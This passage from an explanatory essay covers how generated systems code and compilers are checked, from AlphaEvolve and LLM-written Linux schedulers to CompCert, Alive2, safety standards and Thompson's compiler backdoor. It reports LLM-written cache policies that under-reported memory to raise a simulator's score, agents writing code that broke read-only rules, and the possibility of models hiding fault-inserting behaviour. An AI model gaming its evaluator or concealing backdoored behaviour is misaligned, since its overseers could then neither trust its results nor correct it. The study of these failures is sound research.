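Engineers had to restore the record by hand, which they did in under three hours. By then the fault had reached EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 holds a lease on each of its physical servers and renews it through checks that depend on DynamoDB. The leases had run out during the outage, and when DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases that requests timed out before EC2 could finish them. Once EC2 had recovered, new virtual machines started up before their network connections worked. Health checks failed on healthy machines, and automatic systems took working load balancers (the machines that spread traffic over others) out of service. People who phoned companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Some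 customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not sign in to run queries in any region for over an hour.

Each Enactor worked as programmed, and each step was reasonable on its own. A test would have exposed the fault only if it had reproduced the delay at the right moment. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against applying wrong plans.

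### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centres

Google's generated heuristic came from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs by trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain what the user has to supply: a complete program, which may be very crude, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

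1. It picks an earlier program from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model proposes edits, each of which gives a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. It stores the new program in the database with its scores.

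The database also keeps programs that score less well but work differently, because a search that always built on the highest-scoring program could get stuck with small variations on one idea. To save time, the user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so only candidates that do well on the easy ones go on to the harder ones. The evaluator usually only measures how well a candidate does on the cases it runs and, unlike a program synthesizer's solver, proves nothing about it. The version that Novikov and colleagues describe used two of Google's models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. Google's earlier system, FunSearch, had evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

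Borg is the cluster manager for Google's data centres. It has to avoid what VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls "stranded resources", which are left over when a machine has run out of one resource but not of others. Suppose one machine has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory free, another has 12 cores and 16 gigabytes free, and a new job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes. Placing the job on the second machine would use up all its memory and leave eight cores idle. Placing it on the first would leave nothing idle, and the second machine could still take another job. Real decisions are harder because future jobs are unknown.

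In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had found a simple heuristic for this problem. The heuristic had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The figure is Google's own, and outsiders can't check it because they have no access to Borg.

Google DeepMind also valued the heuristic because it is readable code, which engineers can interpret, debug, predict and deploy more easily. Engineers could instead train a neural network to make each decision, but Dwivedula and colleagues point out that such a network is opaque, needs its own systems for training and operation, and takes time to run at every decision. AlphaEvolve's language models run only during the search, and they produce ordinary code that a programmer can review and a compiler can translate.

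A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described other uses but gave no new figure for Borg. AlphaEvolve helped find better cache policies in two days, where earlier efforts had taken people months. It also changed how Google's database Spanner reorganizes its files, which cut the data written per request by 20%. Google has also applied AlphaEvolve to training its own language models. These are again the company's own claims.

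### Cheap tests for systems code

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) expect this kind of search to take over much of the work of designing such algorithms. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, they argue that a generator's usefulness depends on how well people can tell its good answers from its bad ones. It can be hard to verify that a program does what somebody wanted, but researchers can evaluate a scheduler or load balancer by running the system on typical work and measuring its speed. They add that correctness is usually easy to check too. For example, a test can check whether a load balancer has assigned every task. The code that needs to change is often short enough for people to read, and researchers can try candidates in a simulator before using them on a real system.

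They tested the idea with OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. One search found a method for reassigning the parts of a large language model to processors, and this method ran five times as fast as the best-known one. Another produced a scheduler for "spot" machines, which cloud companies rent out cheaply but can take back at any time. It saved roughly 30% more than a scheduler designed by experts. Most searches took a few hours and cost between a few dollars and several tens of dollars. According to a survey of 31 doctoral students, systems researchers spend over 40% of their time designing and evaluating algorithms, so automating both cheaply would matter.

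The argument is strongest for speed, which a benchmark measures directly, and weaker for correctness, because a program can pass an easy check and still contain a serious fault. Dwivedula and colleagues showed this by letting language models write eviction policies with few restrictions. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and libCacheSim, a cache simulator that counts how many requests a cache can answer from its own store.

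In one experiment, researchers ran an evolutionary search for fifty rounds. Several of the resulting cache policies, including the one with the best score, reported that they needed 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per item when they used up to 40. The simulator used the reported size to decide whether another item would fit. Suppose a cache has room for a million bytes and each item takes 100 bytes. With 40 bytes of bookkeeping per item, about 7,100 items fit. With a reported 16 bytes, the simulator lets in about 8,600, a fifth more than the cache could hold. The cache then serves more requests, and the score goes up although the policy is no better. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a program raises the evaluator's score without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure. After the researchers corrected the error by hand, the best policy was comparable to several that people had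 written.

In another experiment, they gave the coding agent Claude Code access to the simulator's source code and had it write ten policies. Four of them changed internal counters that policies were only supposed to read. One released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. This fault never occurred in the test runs, so an evaluator that only compiled and ran the policy would have accepted it.

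A simulator covers only the effects its developers thought to include. It may leave out the memory a policy actually uses, as libCacheSim did here, or the time the policy takes to make a decision. Recorded requests also stay the same under a new policy, whereas real users may try again or give up when a service is slow. A rare coincidence like the delayed Enactor appears in a simulation only if somebody puts it there. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to build a simulator of an operating system or database that is accurate and needs little compute. Researchers use simulators anyway because a search may need hundreds of evaluations, and a single one on a real system can take hours.

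### Restricting what the model may write

Dwivedula and colleagues responded to these faults by giving the model much less to write. They first tried a narrow task: an existing policy picked eight items, and the model's code only chose which of the eight to drop. This produced no unsafe code but hardly any improvement. Their system, Vulcan, gives the model a larger task. The model writes a function that makes the decision, while developers write the code that collects information and carries out decisions.

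The function either computes a number, such as how many copies of a service to run, or scores each candidate so that the system can rank them. CPU scheduling and cache eviction are ranking problems. The function is stateless, meaning it keeps no data of its own between decisions. The model can request a moving average or a count of recent events from a library that people have written and reviewed. This removes most opportunities for mistakes like the wrong bookkeeping size, because the model no longer does any bookkeeping.

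One of Vulcan's results decides which pages of memory to move from slow to fast storage. For each page, it uses two averages of how often programs access the page. The `fast` average follows recent changes closely, and `slow` lags behind. Apart from a safeguard against division by very small numbers, the score is

`fast * (1 + 0.55 * min(fast/slow, 2.5))`

A page with a steady 100 accesses has an average of 100 on both measures and scores 155. A page whose `fast` average is 80 and whose `slow` average is 40 scores 168, so it moves first even though programs currently use it less. An engineer can easily see that the rule favours pages whose use is increasing, and can consider whether that suits a particular workload.

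The model must write its function in Anvil, a small language made for Vulcan. Anvil has numbers, conditions and loops with a fixed limit, but no pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), no way to reserve memory, and no function calls that could go on forever. An Anvil program therefore cannot read memory it shouldn't, gradually use up all the memory, or run without end. This guarantee holds only if the library functions are safe too, so they are part of the trusted base (everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold). The guarantee also doesn't cover the quality of the decisions, so an eviction policy that always drops the most useful item would still be a valid Anvil program.

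The restrictions did not seem to reduce performance much. For spot machines in a single region, Vulcan's scheduler saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple rule, about 1.7 times as much as the scheduler from an unrestricted Berkeley-style search. It also saved 4.9 times as much as the best scheduler written by people, although that scheduler did worse than the simple rule in 52% of cases. For machines in several regions, Vulcan's savings were about 7% smaller than those from the unrestricted search. Repeating the searches could change differences of this size, since a model's output varies from run to run.

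Vulcan's results for caches were more mixed. Its policies beat all nine competing policies in two of the 32 cases and came in the top three in 13. Simulations with them took on average 13.4 times as long as with a policy that drops the oldest item. The memory rule above gives some reason to trust tests on imitated hardware. Dwivedula and colleagues developed the rule with one program on a machine that imitated slow memory. On real hardware, it beat an expert's policy by 14% on that program and matched it on three others.

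### What the kernel checks

Generating schedulers for Linux is riskier because they run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops every program. Linux's default scheduler, EEVDF, has to work acceptably on everything from laptops to large servers. Since version 6.12, the sched_ext framework has let administrators load a different scheduler, written as an eBPF program, while the machine is running. eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel, which accepts each one only if a component called the eBPF verifier finds it safe.

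The verifier examines the paths a program could take and keeps track of what each variable could contain at every point. Here, a program looks up an entry in a table and adds one to a count in that entry:

```
entry = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&table, &key);
entry->count = entry->count + 1;
```

The verifier rejects this code because the lookup returns a null pointer if the table has no such entry, and the second line would then access invalid memory. If the programmer puts the second line inside `if (entry) { ... }`, the verifier accepts it. The verifier also rejects programs that could read past the end of a block of memory, loop without limit or fail to release a lock. It rejects any program it can't prove safe, even one that would never have caused trouble.

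All of these rules concern how the program runs. Whether it makes good decisions is a separate matter. A scheduler that always put one favoured application first could satisfy every rule while other tasks waited indefinitely, which engineers call starvation. Finding such faults takes other checks, and some faults can escape all of them:

| Fault in a generated scheduler | Where it can come to light |
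|---|---|
| Invalid memory access, a missing null check, an unlimited loop | The eBPF verifier, before the scheduler starts |
| A task that waits so long that it stalls | sched_ext, which can remove the scheduler while it is running |
| Background work that slows to a crawl but never quite stops | Measurements of the background work |
| Lower performance than the default scheduler | A benchmark on a realistic workload |
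| A failure under an unusual load or timing | Possibly only in production |

### Agents that write Linux schedulers

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tried the most direct approach, giving Claude Code an empty folder and full permissions and asking it for an eBPF scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. Only one of three attempts succeeded. It took 33 minutes and 221 calls to the model, and cost $6. They estimate that an expert could do the job in five minutes. Of the other two attempts, one ended with pseudocode and the other produced a tool for observing a scheduler. They write in their introduction that this approach "often degrades performance", but in their detailed account they report only that the code did worse than EEVDF for some workloads. The agent also needed full control of the machine and could have crashed it during testing.

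SchedCP gives an agent tools for measuring a workload, a library of existing schedulers and a series of checks for the schedulers it writes. After a scheduler passes the eBPF verifier, a separate analysis looks for starvation and unfairness, and the scheduler has to run in an isolated virtual machine. It then goes into limited use, and SchedCP withdraws it if performance drops. With these tools, the agent needed 2.5 minutes and $0.45 to write a scheduler.

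The largest gains came from choosing among schedulers that people had already written. With one of them, the Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast as with EEVDF. On another benchmark, the agent's first choice was worse than EEVDF, but after three rounds of feedback it found one with 1.6 times EEVDF's throughput.

SchedCP also generated a new scheduler for batches of 39 short tasks and one long one, and reduced average latency by 20% by starting the longest task first. With eight cores, 39 one-minute tasks and one ten-minute task, for example, a long task that starts last waits four minutes for a core, and the batch takes 14 minutes. If it starts first, the other seven cores finish the short tasks in six minutes, and the batch takes ten. The rule is old, and the agent's contribution was to recognize where it applied. Zheng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran each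 case three times on one of two machines, with a model that is now more than a year old.

### MorphSched's rule for accepting a scheduler

In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) generated new schedulers on a larger scale with the more recent GPT-5.5. MorphSched first measures how an application performs under EEVDF while another program competes with it. The model then writes a plan for the scheduler, then the definitions that the scheduler's two parts must share, and finally the parts themselves: an eBPF program for the kernel and an ordinary program that loads it and collects statistics.

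If the compiler or verifier rejects the code, the model receives the error and revises the code. Zhang and colleagues report that over repeated repairs, the model tends either to add redundant checks until the verifier accepts the code, which slows down a part of the kernel that runs constantly, or to remove the logic that caused the error, which defeats the scheduler's purpose. MorphSched therefore returns to an earlier version when repairs stop making progress, and gives the model information about what has already failed. If the code runs safely but performs poorly, MorphSched prompts the model for a different strategy instead of another repair.

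It also needs a definition of good performance. For a web server or database, Zhang and colleagues use p99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests get an answer. A model that is told only to reduce this number may do so by starving everything else on the machine. MorphSched therefore calculates two shortfalls and accepts a scheduler only if both are zero:

```
latency shortfall    = max(0, (p99 latency - target) / target)
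background shortfall = max(0, required share - share kept)
```

The target is a fraction of the latency under EEVDF. "Share kept" is the throughput of the competing background program, also relative to EEVDF. Suppose p99 latency under EEVDF is 10 milliseconds, the target is 8, and the background program must keep 85% of its throughput. Three invented candidates would come out as follows:

| p99 latency | Background throughput kept | Latency shortfall | Background shortfall | Result |
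|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 20% | 0 | 0.65 | Rejected |
| 7.5 ms | 90% | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| 9 ms | 95% | 0.125 | 0 | Rejected |

The candidate with 5 milliseconds would win on latency alone, even though it cuts the background program's throughput by four-fifths. MorphSched also combines the shortfalls into a score that ranks rejected candidates, so that the model can learn from near misses. The score includes a small reward for total throughput, but its weight is too low to offset a shortfall.

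### What MorphSched achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested MorphSched on five machines with four applications, each running alone and against five kinds of background work. The generated schedulers beat EEVDF in all 120 configurations, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. The average combines two measures, a reduction in p99 latency for three of the applications and an increase in throughput for the fourth. The schedulers won every time partly because MorphSched generated a separate one for each configuration, searched for one that beat EEVDF there, and then measured it in the same configuration. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a scheduler would perform on another machine or with other background work.

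Average latency, which MorphSched did not optimize, got worse by up to 8.7% in nine of the 90 configurations where it was reported. Another comparison gives a 97% gain for the database Redis, which is above the paper's stated maximum, so its exact figures need some caution. Zhang and colleagues also compared MorphSched with five schedulers written by people in six selected cases, and it had the best result in four. When Redis competed with a processor-heavy program, two of the older schedulers did better, although they were not designed for that combination.

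In a selection of cases, MorphSched made 69 attempts. Compiler or verifier errors ended 12, 33 produced a scheduler that missed its performance target, and 24 succeeded. More than half of the schedulers that passed the verifier were therefore not good enough to use, and other checks were needed to detect this. The overall failure rate may have been higher, because Zhang and colleagues counted a successful run for each case that had one.

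When MorphSched was tested without its records of earlier repairs and strategies, its search failed more often in a case with a processor-heavy application, and one scheduler performed far worse than EEVDF before the search recovered. In a case with Redis, both versions found useful schedulers, but the full version found them sooner. With only two cases, chance could explain part of the difference. The test also removed both kinds of record together, so it can't show which of them helped. In a separate test with models from three companies, MorphSched got better results than EEVDF in all six cases, and no model was consistently the best, which suggests that MorphSched doesn't depend on one particular model.

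Zhang and colleagues do not consider the schedulers ready for production. They would want stronger analysis of the code, longer stress tests and safeguards for each installation. One scheduler they describe in detail met both of its goals, cutting the p99 latency of Redis by 22.8% while the background program kept 89.2% of its throughput. But it may not work as well in production, because it recognizes the background program by its name, `stress-ng`, a tool used only to put load on a computer. If Redis shared a server with a nightly backup instead, the scheduler would still give Redis priority when Redis woke up, but it would treat the backup as an ordinary task and not hold it back.

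## Can the tool that generates the code be trusted?

Compilers are the generators that programmers trust most, and they still contain faults. The version of GCC in Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 mistranslated this C function:

```
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

Since 1 is not greater than 255, the function should return 0. The compiled code returned 1, even with optimization switched off. The function is correct, so nobody could have found the fault by reading it.

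### Random programs as tests

Yang, Chen and colleagues reported this fault and hundreds of others in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They had built Csmith, which generates random C programs for testing compilers. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If two compilers agree and a third does not, the third is probably wrong. The method needs no test oracle, meaning a separate source for the correct checksum.

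Generating the test programs is difficult because each must have only one meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. If a random program depended on any of them, its checksum could differ between two correct compilers. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code during generation, discards pieces that break the rules, and adds checks around arithmetic that might overflow. The vote also works only if compilers fail in different ways. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program.

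In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, an open-source compiler that C++, Rust and Swift programmers use. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Eleven of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimization switched off.

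Random programs are much stranger than ordinary ones, so these numbers do not measure how often working programmers encounter compiler bugs. In a run of a million random programs, the rate of wrong code stayed below 0.05% in every version of GCC but reached 7.5% in one version of LLVM. Developers have also had fifteen years since then to fix the bugs such tests find. But Yang and colleagues warned that people who generate code automatically can encounter bugs quite often, because their code uses combinations of features that are rare in hand-written code and standard test suites.

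### What CompCert's proof covers

CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute INRIA, did much better. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq, a system for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains the theorem they proved. If a C program never does anything undefined and CompCert produces assembly code (machine instructions in readable form) from it, the assembly code behaves as the C program prescribes. This covers all the behavior an outsider can observe, namely whether the program stops or runs forever and what it reads and writes.

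A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so developers have to use ordinary testing to check that theirs accepts useful ones. The theorem also does not apply to a program that reads past the end of an array. When a program is well defined, though, anything an engineer has proved about the observable behaviour of its source code also holds for the compiled code, and the engineer does not have to prove it again.

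Yang and colleagues spent about six processor-years testing CompCert. They found no faults in its "middle end", the part that rewrites and optimizes the intermediate form, though they had found some there in every other compiler they tested. They found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the part that reads C source, which the proof did not then cover. One of them made the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` come out as 0 instead of 1. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of that part. Two other bugs produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof's description of the processor omitted the size limit, and only the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction. The tests did not cover floating-point code, strings or recursion, because Csmith did not generate them.

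A proof about a compiler depends on a trusted base. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines this base for CompCert. It includes Coq, in which users have found about one critical bug a year, although an honest developer is very unlikely to exploit one by accident. It also includes the tool that translates CompCert's Coq code into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, the assembler, and the linker, which joins separately compiled files. Real errors have come from simpler parts. One variant of CompCert chose the right instruction, "nand", but printed "and". In CompCert itself, unproved code for copying blocks of memory contained a wrong test that could produce wrong code without warning on four processor families.

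CompCert's description of its target processors also contained several mistakes. Some operations overwrite a register that the description listed as untouched. None of these mistakes seems to have caused wrong code, because CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers. But adding a common optimization for functions that call no others would have made CompCert produce wrong code on some processors while every proof still succeeded. The proof checker can only compare the compiler with the description, so somebody has to check that the description matches the real processor.

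### Checking one translation at a time

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and changes constantly, so nobody is likely to prove all of it correct soon. Translation validation instead checks each of the compiler's outputs against its input, without verifying the compiler itself.

Suppose a compiler replaces the division `x / 2` with the faster shift `x >> 1`, which moves the binary digits one place to the right:

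| x | x / 2 in C | x >> 1, the usual arithmetic shift |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| -4 | -2 | -2 |
| -3 | -1 | -2 |

Division in C rounds towards zero, but the shift rounds down. A validator passes the formula `x / 2 ≠ x >> 1` to an SMT solver, which searches for a 32-bit integer that makes it true. The solver might return -3, and the validator then rejects the translation. The shift is wrong for every odd negative number, which is a quarter of all inputs, yet it would pass every test with a positive value.

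A correct compiler adds 1 to negative numbers before shifting. Since a true comparison counts as 1 in C, the replacement can be `(x + (x < 0)) >> 1`. For -3, this shifts -2 and gives -1. The solver finds no difference between this version and the division for any of the 4.3 billion possible values of x. If the programmer declares x as unsigned, it can't be negative, so the plain shift is also correct and the validator accepts it.

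Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that their validator checks refinement: for every input, the new code may do only what the old code was allowed to do. It doesn't require the old and new code to always give equal results, because that would forbid changes that C allows, such as GCC's replacement of `x + 1 > x` with "true".

### What Alive2 found in LLVM

That validator, Alive2, works on LLVM's intermediate form and needs no changes to the compiler. It follows each loop for only a limited number of rounds and stops after a set time, to keep the solver's work manageable. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran it on about 36,000 small functions from LLVM's own test suite. LLVM's main development version seldom fails these tests, but Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement, of which 15 came from faults in Alive2 or from tests that such a tool was bound to fail. The ordinary tests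 had missed the rest because they compare LLVM's output with a pattern that a developer wrote, and the pattern can be wrong too. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication.

Some of the bugs came from disagreement about what the intermediate form means. LLVM marks the results of certain undefined calculations as "poison". One rewrite replaced "if x then y, otherwise false" with "x and y". The two are the same when x and y are ordinary true or false values, but if x is false and y is poison, the original gives false without using y, while the replacement gives poison. The written definition of LLVM's language was vague about how this kind of conditional treats poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, which led to wrong machine code in real use. They had to get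 the developers to agree on one reading before anyone could tell which parts were at fault.

On whole programs, Alive2 settled far fewer cases. Lopes and colleagues compiled five applications, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,000 functions before and after optimization. Alive2 proved 22% of the changes correct and found 84 violations, most of them from the rewrite above. More than half of the cases used features it did not support, and nearly all the others ran out of time or memory. In a separate test, it caught 29 of 36 bugs that other people had reported. The team also found six bugs in the SMT solver that could have caused wrong answers, so the solver is part of Alive2's trusted base.

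Leroy shows how to combine an unverified compiler with a validator so that the pair satisfies the same theorem as a verified compiler, whatever the unverified compiler does. Someone must prove that the validator never accepts a wrong translation, and the pair must output a translation only if the validator accepts it. This approach makes sense when the validator is smaller and simpler than the compiler, and CompCert's developers have used it for some optimizations.

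### Two checked translations in a nuclear plant

The French company Framatome uses both methods for software that can shut down a nuclear reactor. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe the process, with the caveat that both work for Framatome. Engineers draw a diagram from more than 100 kinds of ready-made blocks, much as in Simulink. A generator turns the diagram into C, which consists mostly of calls to the blocks. The standard for such software, IEC 60880, requires protection against errors that translation tools introduce, so a second program reads the C and checks it against the diagram:

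1. Every block in the C, with its parameters, matches one in the diagram, and no others exist.
2. The same is true of every input, output and network message.
3. Every connection joins the same blocks in the same way as in the diagram.
4. If one block feeds another, the C calls it first.

A diagram usually allows many correct orders of calls, so the checker cannot compare the order with a single correct list. For example, an addition and a comparison that do not feed each other can run in either order. Where the connections form a loop through a delay, the checker splits the delay into two parts and assigns one to the next cycle.

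Framatome requires that the checker share no source code with the generator, because a fault in shared code could cause an error and also hide it. If the checker accepts the C, CompCert compiles it. The generated C copies many small groups of values. CompCert did this copying slowly, using the same kind of unproved code in which Monniaux and Boulmé had reported a silent bug. Berard and colleagues have moved most of that work into the part of the compiler covered by the proof. With this change and a better ordering of variables, the functions that bring in the input values ran 1.9 times as fast on average in a test on 82 processors. Framatome has not yet put the change into its product. Berard and Kreckel expect the finished system will still need full testing, since neither check can show that the engineers drew the right diagram.

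### Proofs that travel with the code

Sometimes the person who runs a program has no access to its source and no reason to trust the company that compiled it. Proof-carrying code applies the idea of checking each output to this situation. The producer's compiler supplies machine code and a proof that the code has some stated property, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The user runs a small checker to confirm that the proof is valid and applies to this code. Leroy points out that the user then needs to trust only the checker, not the producer or the compiler.

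If somebody alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the program, or the altered program still has the proven property. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking one is usually quick, so the producer does the hard part. The eBPF verifier receives no proof and has to analyze the program itself to determine whether it is safe. Neither a proof of memory safety nor the verifier's approval shows that the program does its job.

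### What safety standards ask of a generator

Aircraft and car manufacturers seldom have proofs like these for their tools. Instead, their standards require more evidence about a tool when the manufacturer wants to skip more checking. For civil aircraft, DO-178C governs the software and its companion DO-330 governs the tools. A manufacturer must qualify a tool only if it replaces or reduces a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks the tool's output. TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* (2026) explains that the effort is meant to be in proportion to the risk from the tool's errors.

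DO-330 has five levels of tool qualification. A generator that writes code for the most critical software, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, needs the highest level, TQL-1, which is about as demanding as the rules for the flight software itself. Somebody has to specify exactly what the tool must do, test it against each requirement, track its known faults and control every change to it. A test tool that can miss an error but can't introduce one into the software usually needs only the lowest level, TQL-5.

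A team with a qualified generator such as SCADE's can skip most of its review of the generated C against the diagram. It still has to test the compiled program, because the C then goes through an ordinary compiler, which manufacturers rarely qualify. Leroy mentions companies that switch off all optimization, which makes the program slower, and review the assembly code by hand, which is expensive.

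Under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, a manufacturer sets a tool's confidence level by judging whether a fault in the tool could introduce or conceal an error in safety-related software, and how likely later steps are to catch that error. Suppose a team generates C for a cruise control. A fault in the generator could introduce an error, such as a wrong sign. If the team compares the generated C with the simulated diagram thoroughly enough that it would almost certainly catch the error, the generator is at level TCL1 and needs no qualification. If the team puts the C straight into the car, the generator is at TCL3. At that level, for the most dangerous functions, the standard recommends that the team either run its own tests to validate the tool or choose one developed under a safety standard.

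### Language models under these rules

Both standards already allow engineers to use an unqualified language model to write code if other steps check everything it produces. This saves them the work of writing the code but not of checking it. Some companies use such tools widely for other purposes. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an assistant that helps its engineers write software, one of more than 70 generative AI applications at the company, and says the assistant has cut some work from days to moments. The article is promotional and is not evidence that Boeing has reduced its checks on flight software.

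A manufacturer would have to qualify the model to leave out checks, and engineers see little prospect of that yet. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, discussed the question at a workshop in London in June 2026. Its workshop slides, *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), are a working draft by engineers, not a regulator's ruling. They describe the results of AI tools as approximate and not deterministic, which fits badly with a process that relies on predictable tools. They also raise the questions of how to estimate a tool's error rate and how to explain the way it reached a result. The slides conclude that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes.

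According to ELISA's slides *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), the draft of ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI, has an appendix about classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides also list an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026, but it mainly concerns AI inside aeronautical products rather than the tools engineers use to develop them.

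Regulators have mostly worked on other uses of AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put a first proposal on trustworthy AI out for consultation and planned a second for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA noted that it may be hard to write requirements that fully describe how systems that learn from data behave. That also makes a model hard to qualify, since qualification starts from a written list of what the tool must do.

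The US FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors, not for manufacturers. The aviation consultancy JDA Solutions says in *BWB and AI* that the FAA has no rule or official guidance for judging an aircraft design made with AI. It expects the agency to treat the AI's output as design data that must meet existing safety requirements. If the FAA took the same view of code, it would judge the code rather than the model that wrote it.

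### Thompson's corrupted compiler

The methods so far deal with accidental mistakes, but somebody could also corrupt a compiler on purpose. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading source code would not reveal such tampering. Two security analysts, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, had warned of the danger ten years earlier in a study of another operating system, Multics.

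Thompson's argument depends on the fact that a new version of a compiler is usually compiled with an older version of itself. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password, chosen by the attacker, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The password program's source shows nothing wrong, but the change is visible in the compiler's source. So the attacker also makes the compiler add both changes to the result whenever it compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The source of both programs is now clean, but every new compiler built with the corrupted one is corrupted too, and so is every password program these compilers produce.

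A proof like CompCert's would not rule out this attack, because CompCert is itself compiled by an OCaml compiler that the proof does not cover. Csmith would probably not detect it either, since a compiler corrupted in this way compiles random programs correctly. People could read the compiler's machine code, but there is an enormous amount of it, and the attacker could also corrupt the tools used to read it.

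Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answered Thompson with a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and confirm that the result is an exact copy of the suspect.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result contains different instructions from the suspect, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave in the same way.
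3. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
4. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the compilers in steps 1 and 3 come from the same source and follow the same rules, so they must produce the same output from the same input. If the suspect is corrupted, it copies its hidden changes into the output of step 1. The compiler in step 3 was built without the suspect and lacks those changes, so the outputs differ. Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler corrupted for the test.

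The test assumes that the second compiler translates this one source correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden changes, although it may be slow and have faults that don't affect this source. The source of the compiler being tested must be complete and must determine its output exactly, because a compiler that writes the current time into its output would fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it. The computers and programs that carry out the steps must also be free of tampering. An attacker could defeat the test by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways, but each additional unrelated compiler makes this harder. The test shows only that the compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to check the source for malicious changes.

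### Which assurances carry over to language models

These methods make different demands on the generator and its input:

| Assurance | Must the input have an exact meaning? | Must the generator be fixed and repeatable? | Use with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the generator | Yes | Yes | Not possible for requests in English |
| Comparing several generators | Yes, or differences are hard to interpret | Preferably | Can expose errors, but models may share them |
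| Translation validation | Yes | No | Possible if the input is itself code |
| Proof-carrying code | Only the property to be proved | No | Possible for properties such as memory safety |
| Tool qualification | The tool's requirements must be exact | Yes | A poor fit with current standards |
| Diverse double-compiling | Yes | Yes | Only for the compilers that process the model's code |

Comparison is a weaker test for models than for compilers. When two models write different programs from the same prompt, one may be wrong, or the prompt may allow both. When they agree, they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Even programmers working separately tend to make some of the same mistakes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, citing an earlier experiment with independently written programs.

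Wheeler's test has no counterpart for the model itself. The numbers inside a model come from training, not from readable source that people could inspect and recompile with an unrelated tool to get the same numbers. Someone who wanted a model to insert faults in rare circumstances could therefore hide that behaviour more easily than in a compiler, and this worry grows when models help build their successors.

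A model's record is also a poor guide to its next program. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt. The developer may also replace the model with a new version, and users must then collect the evidence again. By contrast, a proof or check of a particular program remains valid as long as the program, its specification and the machine stay the same.

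Translation validation is especially useful here because it doesn't depend on who or what wrote the new code. One version of Alive2 takes two files and checks whether the second refines the first. If a language model replaced `x / 2` with `x >> 1` to speed up a function, Alive2 could reject the change with a counterexample such as -3.

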